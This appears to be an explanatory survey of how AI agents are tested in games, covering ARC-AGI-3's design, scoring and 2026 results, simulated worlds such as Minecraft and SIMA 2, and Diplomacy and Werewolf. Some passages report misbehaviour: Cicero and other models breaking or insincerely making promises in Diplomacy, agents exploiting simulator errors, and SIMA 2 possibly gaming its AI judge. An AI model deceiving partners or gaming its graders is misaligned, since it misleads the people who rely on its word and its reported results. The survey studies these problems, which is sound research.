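One example in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* is cd82, a game in which one key turns a container and another applies paint. The player has to work out that the aim is to copy a pattern in the top left corner, which means turning the container the right way each time before applying paint.

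Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the games assume only core knowledge, meaning the ideas about objects, purpose and geometry on Chollet's list, along with basic physics such as gravity. The designers ruled out numbers, letters, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go".

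The designers checked that two games were different enough by comparing the lengths of programs that solve them. If one program could solve both games and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. For example, if each game had a 200-line solution, a single program of 200 lines or fewer that solved both would be a warning sign.

The designers also ran random play for up to a million steps and required that it beat no level after the tutorial. They had learned from a 2025 preview in which, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*, random search could beat some of the games. The preview's winning agent, a neural network that predicted which actions would change the screen, scored 12.58% on three hidden games without needing to understand them.

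### Why the hidden games differ from the public ones

Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are used to test companies' models, and 55 are used in an annual competition. The 110 hidden games are harder than the public ones and share few of their mechanics.

ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games because the format of the two earlier ARC tests seems to have become familiar to AI models. Those tests consist of grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, and the puzzle files store each colour as a digit. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt didn't name any colours or mention ARC. The model's reasoning still correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, so it had almost certainly seen many ARC puzzles in training.

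This does not show that Gemini had seen the hidden puzzles, and knowing the colours does not solve any of them. ARC Prize's concern, like Chollet's about generated game levels, is that a developer can have a model invent and solve millions of puzzles similar to the public ones, then train on the successful reasoning. If the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, this training prepares a model for them too, even though nobody has leaked anything.

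Because the public and hidden games are separate sets, public scores are a poor guide to hidden ones. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes an agent that completed 143 of the 183 public levels but scored 16.5% on the competition's hidden games. Time may explain some of the drop, because the agent had nine hours for each set and the hidden set is larger.

### Testing people

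ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game, with a prompt to stop after 20 minutes, and earned $5 for every game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level.

ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145, or 42%, reached the end. All ten players who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The hidden games are harder than the public ones.

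In *momom2's Shortform*, a forum user called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", because the rules for choosing games and calculating scores guarantee a high human result. The criticism of the human figure is fair, since OpenAI later estimated from the gameplay records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. But even 48% was far above any model's score in March, so the choice of metric exaggerated a real gap.

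### The scoring formula

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how many levels an agent completes and how many actions it needs. Reasoning and other internal steps are free. The paper gives the score for level *l* as

S_l = min(1.15, h_l / a_l)²

and the score for a game with *n* levels, of which the agent completes the first *k*, as

E = min[(1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1·S_1 + 2·S_2 + … + n·S_n) / (1 + … + n)]

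- a_l is the number of actions the agent takes on the level.
- h_l is the human baseline, the median number of actions among people who completed the level. With an even number of people, it is the slower of the two in the middle.
- S_l is zero for any level the agent does not complete.

The benchmark score is the average of E over all games.

Suppose five people complete level 3 of a six-level game, in 14, 17, 20, 26 and 41 actions. The baseline is 20. An agent that takes 40 actions scores (20/40)² = 0.25. Level 3 has a weight of 3 out of 21 (1 + 2 + … + 6), so it adds 3.6 percentage points to the game score, compared with 14.3 for an agent that matches the baseline. If the agent matched the baseline on the first two levels and never finished the fourth, its game score would be (1 + 2 + 0.75) / 21, or about 18%.

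ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, so the slowest possible success earns 4%. The paper is inconsistent about the most a fast agent can score on a level. Its formula applies the cap before squaring, which allows 1.32, but its text gives a maximum of 1.15, as does ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. No game can score above 100%, so the difference affects only how far fast levels can make up for slow ones.

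When the test launched, the human baseline was the second-best player's action count on each level, and no level could score more than 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the switch to the median and the 115% cap to 14 April. ARC Prize had found that one lucky early choice could decide the second-best result. Under the old baseline of 17 actions, the agent in the example above would have scored 0.18 instead of 0.25. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point, and ARC Prize was still using the median in September.

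Even the median is a demanding standard on late levels, because it leaves out people who gave up. Only two of 12 testers finished the last level of sp80, so that level's baseline is the slower of those two.

### Why the first models failed

In March, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize then studied 160 replays of two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1%. The models usually noticed what an action did but didn't work out how it helped them reach the goal. By its sixth move in the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had seen one key turn the container and another apply paint, but it never used them to copy the target pattern.

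Both models also confused the games with familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a maze, as *Breakout*. Passing one level did not always help with the next. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while working from the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets. In general, Opus committed to wrong theories too early, whereas GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea and then moved on to another.

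### The scores of 2026

The table shows results on the hidden games. They come from the launch paper, ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The standard harness is the same for every model. The provider's harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features each company offers with its models. ARC Prize has reported results for both harnesses since September.

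| Model | Month | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Many headlines, including one from the news site TNW, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW later pointed out the mistake in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for two months.

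The standard harness changed slightly during the year. In *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize announced a new prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry notes forward. It did not retest the six earlier models, because that would have cost about $40,000. But Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5% with the new prompt, so the change in wording probably explains little of the later rise.

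Progress was just as fast in the competition, where agents run without internet access on a single graphics processor and have nine hours for all the games. At the end of June, the leading entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 1.21%. It used a small open model that wrote and ran its own Python code. ARC Prize reported that the team's hand-built tools made the agent play worse. Tufa Labs won with 72.56% in the final results, published on 4 December. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

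Another agent, described in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), scored 75.56% on the leaderboard that competitors could see during the contest. It uses short series of actions to test ideas about a game, then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. It runs on a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the same open model that scored 16.5% in Banwait's agent. Frieder credits many separate design and training choices, so the harness alone may not explain the difference.

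### What the two harnesses remember

In the standard harness, a model sees recent screens, recent moves and any notes it has chosen to keep, but loses its private reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this harness also drops the oldest messages once the history passes 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the history can hold at most about 42 screens. A person needs around 50 actions for the sixth level of the game vc33, so if a model plays equally well, the harness will have dropped the level's first screens before the model finishes it.

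The provider's harness keeps the model's private reasoning between actions. When the conversation gets too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction.

OpenAI tested these two settings on the public games. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3% in the official harness, and produced about a sixth as much text. It spent less time on each action because it didn't have to work out the game again, and it followed more consistent strategies. The harness deleted earlier reasoning, which may also explain why GPT-5.5 tended to drop good ideas.

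Banwait argues that perception is the main obstacle. In his test on the first level of ls20, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 actions without finishing when it received the screen as numbers. When it received a picture, it finished in 12 to 24. But this was a single trial on one level, and OpenAI tripled Sol's score while still describing the screen in text. Memory was a major problem for that model, at least.

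With its reasoning turned off, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% in the provider's, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. There should be little private reasoning to preserve when reasoning is off, so most of the gain probably came from the setting that keeps a better record of the game. This is a guess, because neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize gives a score for each setting alone.

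### Harnesses that do more

SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5's score went from about 30% to 100% when NVIDIA researchers put it in a harness with a supervisor and managed memory. But the 100% is for the public games, and the 30% appears to be Opus 5's official score on the hidden ones. The public games are easier, so the harness probably added less than 70 percentage points.

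In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write a simulator of each game and plan with it. Lehrach and colleagues had done the same, but they gave their models the rules. Zeng, Wang and colleagues reached 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. If Opus scored below 80 on a game, Fable played it too and the researchers kept the better result, which somewhat inflates the total.

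A system can also score highly on the public games without any intelligence. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

### Which setting measures the model?

ARC Prize originally refused to use special harnesses for official scores. It argued that an AGI should not need people to prepare it for each new task, and that a harness can contain its designers' solutions. It also had evidence that a harness built for some games does not reliably help on others. A team at Duke University built a harness around three public games, and ARC Prize tried it on the others. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another.

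This argument is a good objection to a harness that engineers build for ARC-AGI-3, but a much weaker one to OpenAI's two settings, because OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and in its programming agent Codex, and trains its models to work with them. Chollet agreed that general settings available to every customer are fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He thought that comparing companies that use different settings could be a problem, but found it acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

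The provider's harness is fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but it also tests how well a model writes notes to itself. That can change the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness but loses to it in the provider's.

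### How Astra played

In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for its notes. One note recorded that on turn 5 the player was at position (24,20), empty-handed and facing west. Others listed the length of each moving part, the coordinates of the controls and the next steps of a plan. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's unusually precise.

In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. A further program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

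With the provider's harness and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, or more so. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even after it learned to finish the games.

### Why ARC Prize does not call this general intelligence

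ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not claim that Astra has reached this, mainly because the games have a narrow format, with deterministic rules and fixed goals, unlike the real world. It had also said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

Most people need less than 20 minutes for an ARC-AGI-3 game, and the games involve no language, no other people and no chance events. Success on 55 of these games is good evidence that a model can work out a small, unfamiliar system, but weak evidence about jobs such as nursing and management, which lack the clear goals of a game.

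ARC Prize warned at launch that a high score would not establish AGI. The warning protects it from the charge of changing its standard later, but also makes the test one-sided, because a low score can still count against AGI. When ARC Prize published its human data, it wrote: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Low scores support that claim only if every AGI would have to pass the test. This is doubtful with the standard harness, since a system might fail only because the harness deletes its reasoning.

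The results also weaken the launch paper's claim that AI reasoning works only in areas where the model already has plenty of knowledge, because Astra did very well on hidden games designed to make such knowledge useless. Training on many similar games could still have helped Astra, and keeping the test games secret does not rule that out.

Efficiency is harder to judge, because the score counts only actions. Astra's run at maximum reasoning in the provider's harness cost $17,332, or about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game, plus the $5 bonus for finishing. Measured by cost, Astra was much less efficient than people, although it needed fewer moves.

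ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether AI can come up with new ideas, which the games in ARC-AGI-3 do not require.

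## Experiments in simulated worlds

An ARC-AGI-3 game is short and shows the player the whole board. A simulated world, such as the landscape of *Minecraft* or a virtual apartment, is harder. The agent sees only what is in front of it, so it has to find its way and remember what it has passed. Many goals also depend on a long chain of smaller ones. To get a diamond in *Minecraft*, a player has to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a stone pickaxe, and use that to mine iron for an iron pickaxe before digging down to the diamonds. Most of these worlds have no final score, so researchers have to decide what counts as success.

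Changes in a persistent world last, so a mistake in the first hour can still matter in the tenth. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) explains why Google DeepMind wants to test agents in *EVE Online*, a space game whose players have shared one universe since 2003. An agent would have to learn new skills without losing old ones, remember more than fits in its context window, and plan over weeks or months. The project begins with an offline copy of the game, away from live players. Moufarek and Bolton report no results yet.

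### The first platforms

Two platforms from 2016 made such experiments much easier. *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation* (Johnson et al., 2016) presents Project Malmo, which lets researchers set up tasks in *Minecraft*, from navigation and survival to collaboration. *DeepMind Lab* (2016) describes a first-person 3D platform for research on general intelligence, in which agents learn from raw pixels and have to discover their task by exploring.

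DeepMind Lab runs on the engine of *Quake III Arena*, a 1999 shooting game. *Unity* (2018), which introduces a rival platform, points out that this engine's simple physics and graphics are far from realistic. Neither platform was in itself a test of generality, because each research group could choose its own tasks and train a separate agent for each one.

### XLand: new tasks in a familiar world

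DeepMind's XLand (2021) generates both worlds and tasks. Its worlds contain ramps, platforms and coloured objects, and its goals combine simple conditions, such as holding a purple cube while staying out of an opponent's sight. DeepMind trained agents on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds and tested them on held-out tasks, including hand-made versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The final agents earned some reward on every test task that people could solve.

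Earning some reward is a weak test, since an agent can do so without playing well. The held-out tasks also combine the same objects and conditions as the training tasks, and each agent trained for about 200 billion steps. Chollet's objection to generated levels therefore applies to XLand too. In 2023, DeepMind tested its Adaptive Agent on a harder problem in an extended XLand, where some rules were hidden and the agent had several attempts at each new task. It improved about as quickly as human players, but only after very extensive training in the same kind of world.

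### Three ways to use Minecraft

In the 2019 MineRL competition, entrants trained agents to obtain a diamond in Minecraft. They could use recordings of human play, but their agents could take only eight million steps in the game during training, a limit intended to reward efficient learning. An agent earned points the first time it obtained each item needed along the way, from 1 for a log to 1,024 for the diamond. No entry obtained a diamond. The winner averaged about 62 points, slightly less than the 67 available for collecting every item up to and including a furnace.

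Later agents succeeded and were major advances in learning methods, but they used far more practice than the original limit allowed. OpenAI's VPT (2022) first learned to imitate about 70,000 hours of online video, then practised by trial and error, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of its ten-minute episodes. DreamerV3 later found diamonds without human examples.

BASALT, a later MineRL competition, used tasks that are easy to describe but hard to score, such as finding a cave, making an attractive waterfall or building a house that suits its village. Human judges watched videos of two players attempting the same task and chose which had done better. A chess-style rating system turned these choices into a ranking. People did much better than the agents in the 2021 and 2022 competitions.

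In Voyager (2023), GPT-4 proposed its own tasks rather than working towards a fixed goal. It wrote a program for each task and revised the program if it failed. Voyager stored working programs in a library of skills that later programs could use. It obtained 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as earlier methods. When the researchers moved it to a new world with an empty inventory, it could use its library to complete tasks it had not attempted before.

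Voyager received a text description of the game world and acted through ready-made commands, so it did not have to see its surroundings or control its character's movements directly. GPT-4, the language model it used, had also been trained on a great deal of text about *Minecraft*. Voyager's results are therefore good evidence that an agent can build on its own earlier work, but weaker evidence that it can explore an unfamiliar world.

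### NetHack and BALROG

*NetHack* is a dungeon game from 1987 with simple graphics, hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects, and a new dungeon in each game. Death is permanent, so an agent can lose thousands of steps of progress through one bad decision. In a 2021 competition, programs with hand-written rules beat neural networks that had learned to play, but neither kind of program came close to finishing the game.

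BALROG (2024) tests language models on *NetHack* and five simpler environments, including text adventures and small grid worlds. For *NetHack*, it uses records of human games to estimate progress by how often players who got equally far went on to win. It uses this measure instead of the game's own score because a player can collect points without getting nearer to winning. The best model in the original study reached about 1.5% on this scale. Several models did worse when they received pictures as well as text.

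BALROG found that models did not always act on rules they could state. When asked, a model could explain that eating rotten food in *NetHack* is dangerous, but during play it sometimes ate it and died. A written test of the rules would have missed this weakness. The models tested date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Household simulators

AI2-THOR, from the Allen Institute for AI, simulates hundreds of rooms with thousands of objects that agents can pick up and use. Digital Trends' *Why teaching robots to play hide-and-seek could be the key* describes an AI2-THOR experiment in which one agent hid objects, such as a tomato or a toilet plunger, and another looked for them. Through play, the agents learned to interpret images almost as well as systems trained on millions of hand-labelled ones.

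Stanford's BEHAVIOR-1K has 1,000 household activities, which its makers chose by asking people what they would like robots to do. A program grades the final state of the home, for example whether all the dishes are in the cupboard. In a 2025 competition with 50 of these activities, the winning system scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks.

*WorldEdge* (2026) tests robots in a simulated world that keeps adding rooms and tasks. Objects stay where the robot leaves them, even after a failure. A learned robot controller passes a task if it moves the right object by at least 3 centimetres, but none of the controllers passed all of the first five tasks more than 10.0% of the time. A system in which a language model planned the robot's actions passed all five 80.0% of the time. This suggests that the controllers fail partly because of poor planning, although the two kinds of system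 differ in other ways.

Physical tasks also seem to be relatively hard for the leading general models. *Dual Exam* (2026) tested ten agents, including one based on GPT-6 Astra, on physical, digital, social and scientific tasks. The best scores were 9.5 out of 100 for handling objects and 47.1 for game environments. Each category has its own tasks and scoring rules, so the difference does not measure exactly how much harder physical tasks are.

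### SIMA 2 and games outside its training

Google DeepMind's SIMA project tests whether one agent can follow instructions in many commercial games. The agent sees the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse, as a person would. The first version succeeded on 34% of tasks in the space game *No Man's Sky*, compared with 60% for people, according to *One Agent, Many Environments*. The agent also did better than versions trained on a single game, which suggests that experience in one game helped in others.

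*SIMA 2* (2025), by DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes a successor to SIMA based on a small Gemini model. The team trained it on human play and then by trial and error in seven commercial games and three research environments. Instructions range from opening a menu to going to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", which requires the agent to work out that the house is red.

SIMA 2 succeeded on 65% of tasks in its training games, compared with 31% for the first SIMA and 71% for people (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The human players knew these games, but some tasks allowed as little as three seconds, and people lost time through inattention and slow connections. They did better without the time limits, which therefore partly explain the small gap between people and SIMA 2.

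The SIMA Team kept two games out of training for a stronger test of generality. They were *ASKA*, a Viking survival game first released in 2024, and *Minecraft*, where the team used 50 kinds of task from the MineDojo benchmark. SIMA 2 beat the first SIMA by more than ten percentage points in both games. It completed 26 of the 50 kinds of *Minecraft* task, while the first SIMA completed two. Each kind of task had 15 different starting worlds, and the agent did not have to succeed in all of them, so 26 out of 50 is not a success rate.

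People who had never played these games succeeded on their first attempt at about 19% of a sample of *Minecraft* tasks and 32% of a sample of *ASKA* tasks. The SIMA Team used only first attempts because people learned the basics of a game within two or three tasks. This makes the comparison with newcomers fair, but it leaves out the fast learning that a test of general intelligence should measure. The team also warned against comparing the rates too closely, since people tended to run out of time, whereas the agent explored badly.

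Gemini models that had not been trained on game controls succeeded on only 3.2% (Flash-Lite) and 7.0% (Pro) of tasks in the training games. The SIMA Team concluded that training on text and images alone is not enough for a model to learn to act in a 3D world. This may be less true of newer models, as GPT-6 Astra has since finished *Portal*, though slowly.

Training for games also made SIMA 2 worse at other tasks. It scored about 8% lower than the original Gemini model on a programming test, 15% lower on a mathematics test and 20% lower on a science test. These losses matter for an agent that is supposed to be general, though the SIMA Team calls them minor.

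SIMA 2 also learned from its own attempts at tasks in *ASKA*. One Gemini model set the tasks, and another scored videos of the attempts for use in training. The agent initially passed less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and after training it passed all of them. But the same scoring model supplied both the training reward and the final grades, so the agent may partly have learned how to get high scores from that model. A more convincing result is that, when a person gave it instructions, the trained agent got much further in the game than before and built a shelter within an hour.

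### Worlds that a neural network generates

A world model predicts what happens next in an environment. Some world models can generate an explorable world by producing each new view from the earlier views and the player's actions. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) does this from a text description or a picture. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind’s Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* reports that it can keep a world running for several minutes and retain up to a minute of what it has shown.

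A system that generates worlds, such as Genie 3, could supply unlimited unfamiliar environments. The SIMA Team let SIMA 2 practise in cities generated by Genie 3, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and then tested it in natural landscapes. SIMA 2 improved on most of the new tasks, which mainly involved finding things. Gemini graded the attempts from video. A conventional game records where every object is, but a generated world may have no such record to check.

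A generated world can also change in ways the agent's actions did not cause. In *Dual Exam*'s pilot study, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the actions and Seedance 2.5, a video generator, showed the results. The agent completed none of the 150 tasks, with up to 20 steps allowed for each. One task was to pack a passport, medicine and a charger into a blue backpack and carry it to the door. Partway through, the backpack became a smaller blue pouch, and the agent continued without responding to the change.

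An automated check found that the generated world kept objects consistent and carried out actions correctly only 26.6% of the time. The agent reacted to 9.2% of the visible errors. It missed problems that a careful person would have noticed, but its score of zero does not measure how well it would have done in a stable world. Even if a world model drew each step correctly 97% of the time, a perfect agent would finish only 54% of 20-step tasks (0.97^20), assuming any error spoiled the task.

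Errors can raise scores too, if a simulated world allows something the real one would not. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied language models that simulate an environment in text. Such a simulator might let an agent open a file that the agent had already deleted. To look for such errors, the researchers had agents play simulated copies of two text games, then replayed the same actions in the real games. The actions remained valid more often when the simulator kept a record of the current state and used notes from past play than when it relied on a prompt alone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that agents trained in a learned world may pick up shortcuts that work only there.

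In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison for robots. They joined 324,000 short generated clips into longer episodes and had people check whether each episode ended the same way as a real robot's attempt. World models from a public competition often overestimated how well the robots would do, because the videos looked plausible even when the robot's actions should have failed. The team's own model came closer to the real success rates, but still tended to overestimate success on tasks that depend on precise contact.

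Some world models give more trustworthy scores than others. *WorldArena* (2026) found that robot scores in one generated world closely followed those in a conventional simulator, while scores in another followed them only weakly. A world model can also have good memory without good control. In the first-person tests of *WorldRoamBench* (2026), Genie 3 ranked first for memory and physics but eighth for following the player's actions.

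*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced Genie 3's successor in October, with sound and more advanced physics. Google acknowledges that Genie 4's objects and visual details can still drift over time (Popular AI, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*). For now, generated worlds are more useful for giving agents varied practice, or finding weaknesses that researchers can check elsewhere, than for producing final scores.

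### Scoring play without a final score

| Method | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones | Items on the way to a diamond | The designers choose the route and the value of each step |
| Human preference | Pairs of BASALT videos | Judges may reward style, and a ranking does not show absolute ability |
| Number of distinct skills or items | Voyager's 63 items | Near-duplicates count separately |
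| Judgement by an AI model | Gemini's scores for SIMA 2 | The judge may see success that did not happen |

Milestone scoring gives agents credit for partial progress, but the number of points assigned to each milestone can determine which agent wins. In the MineRL competition, an agent that made an iron pickaxe in every run but never found a diamond would score 547 points. An agent that found a diamond in 40% of its runs and otherwise stopped after cutting one log would average 629. The second agent would win despite being much less reliable, because it sometimes gets further. Which agent is better depends on the purpose of the test.

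Human judges can assess qualities that are hard to score with a program, such as whether a house suits its village. But an agent can move up the ranking just because the others are poor, and judges who see only a video may miss damage outside the frame. Counting skills avoids fixing a route in advance, but making swords of wood, stone and iron adds three to the total while showing little more ability than making one.

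Automatic checks can also mistake failure for success. SIMA 2's tests detected success in commercial games by reading on-screen text, so an agent could pass by accidentally opening the right menu. The SIMA Team therefore required the text to stay visible for several seconds and, in some tasks, required the agent to stop acting once it had finished. AI judges can make cruder mistakes. In examples from *RoboWorld* (2026), GPT-4o gave success or near-success scores to videos in which almost nothing had changed.

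### From simulation to physical robots

The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same agent in it and in the real world. Gervet, Chintala and colleagues did this in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2023), with robots that had to find objects, such as a chair or a plant, in six unfamiliar homes. The SIMPLER project (2024) started instead with robot controllers trained on real-world data and built simulated copies of their test scenes.

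| Agent and task | Simulation | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Single neural network finds objects in homes | 77% | 23% |
| RT-1, a Google robot controller, picks up a can | 86% | 85% |
| RT-1 moves one object next to another | 44% | 63% |
| RT-1 opens and closes drawers | 73% | 87% |

Gervet and colleagues' network failed in real homes largely because real camera images look different from simulated ones. A second system used one neural network to recognise objects in its camera images, placed them on a map, and used another network to choose where to explore based on the map. It succeeded 90% of the time in the same homes, probably because its choice of where to go depended much less on how the images looked.

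SIMPLER's results show that a carefully matched simulator can come close to reality but can also underestimate a robot's performance. Its scenes copied particular test setups, so the results do not show that a general household simulator would be as accurate.

Agents can also exploit errors in conventional simulators. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Kadian, Truong and colleagues found that navigation agents had learned to slide along walls, which their simulator allowed but a real robot could not do. The correlation between success in simulation and in reality was 0.18. Changing the simulator's settings, including turning off the sliding, raised the correlation to 0.84.

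The SIMA Team hopes that skills learned in games will eventually transfer to robots, but it has not tested SIMA 2 on one. Julian Togelius of NYU was open to the idea in *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. He called playing in real time from images alone "hard mode" and said that the real world is both harder and easier than video games.

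## Experiments with role-play and social games

In most simulated worlds, the surroundings follow fixed rules that an agent can learn, but other players have their own aims and change their behaviour in response to the agent's. A bluff that works in one game may fail in the next because the opponents now expect it. Playing with others may require an agent to work out what they know and want, negotiate, decide whether to keep a promise, and stay in role when questioned.

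### A shooter game with human judges

An early test of this kind, the BotPrize, measured only whether an agent seemed human. Philip Hingston of Edith Cowan University proposed it in 2008 as a Turing test for game bots and ran it as a contest in the shooting game *Unreal Tournament 2004*. Judges played ten-minute matches against people and bots, without chat, and rated how human each one seemed. In 2008, no bot seemed more human than any of the people. In 2012, two bots scored higher than the human players, one of them by imitating whatever its opponent did.

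However, human players averaged a rating of only 41.4% that year, so the judges were poor at recognising people. The contest therefore measured the judges' idea of human play as much as it measured the bots.

### Promises in Diplomacy

*Diplomacy* is a board game in which seven players fight over Europe, and the first to control 18 supply centres wins. Before each move, players exchange private messages and then submit secret orders, which all take effect at the same time. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) explains that each unit has a strength of 1, plus 1 for every unit that supports it, and that no luck is involved. Taking a defended province usually requires another player's help, but the rules don't enforce promises to help.

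Meta's agent Cicero entered an anonymous online league in 2022. Over 40 games, it scored more than twice the human average and placed in the top 10% of players who had taken part in more than one game. A language model wrote its messages, while a planning program predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's.

It is less clear how much the messages contributed. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis that attributes Cicero's success mainly to better strategy. Another Meta agent, Diplodocus, was very strong in a version of the game without messages. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Zijlstra recalls that the agent moved into one of his home centres early, which players often see as an act of war, and still finished in an extremely strong position.

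Meta designed Cicero to be largely honest and never to betray an ally intentionally, but *AI Agents Deceived Players to Reach Diplomacy Top 10%* (Cross, 2026) reports that Cicero made promises it never intended to keep. Cicero made a new plan every turn and could drop one it had honestly announced, so a broken promise alone does not prove that the promise was insincere.

Duffy and colleagues tested language models that, unlike Cicero, had not been trained on records of human *Diplomacy* games. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, which was much weaker than the best models they tested. The score adds up the years a model survived, the supply centres it held and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 points and Gemma 3 12B came last with 29.4. A model seems to get 25 points just for surviving until the final year, so these totals understate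 the differences between the models.

o3 was almost level with the runner-up, Kimi-K2, in games with messages and 3.1 points ahead in games without them. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours had made it less likely to take their territory. A more aggressive prompt also had a large effect, raising Devstral-Small's record as France from three wins in ten games to nine.

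The team also measured how often four of the models broke promises. One copy of GPT-4o looked for promises in the messages, and another compared them with the orders that followed. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. The models mostly kept promises to stay neutral but broke 66% to 76% of promises to support another player's units. Some of these broken promises may have been mistakes, since the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid and the models had particular trouble with support orders.

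Two experiments use variants of the game. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives all seven seats to Claude Opus 4.6, each with a different historical persona. This setup can show how a persona or a starting position affects play, but it can't rank models. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses a version that rewards players for having more supply centres than units, so several players can do well at once.

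### Hidden roles

In *Werewolf*, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team, and the others try to identify them by talking. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-player version for Kaggle's platform. Two players are werewolves, who know each other and choose a victim each night. A seer learns one player's role per night, a doctor protects one player per night, and the other four are ordinary villagers. Each day, the survivors discuss what happened and vote on whom to exile.

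The researchers first tested whether the rules were fair by having Gemini 3 Pro play as all eight players. The village won 73% of games under the standard rules. The seer could reveal itself immediately and the doctor could then protect it every night, which left the werewolves little chance to deceive anyone. After several rule changes, including a ban on protecting the same player twice in a row, the village won 57%.

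Eight models then played 31,472 games. Because a win depends partly on teammates and on the role, the researchers estimated each model's strength in each role. Gemini 3 Pro came first, and replacing any other model with it improved a team's results in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly as the seer, who has to share information without attracting suspicion. Simpler measures were misleading. For example, survival is a poor measure of a seer's skill because sacrificing the seer can win the game.

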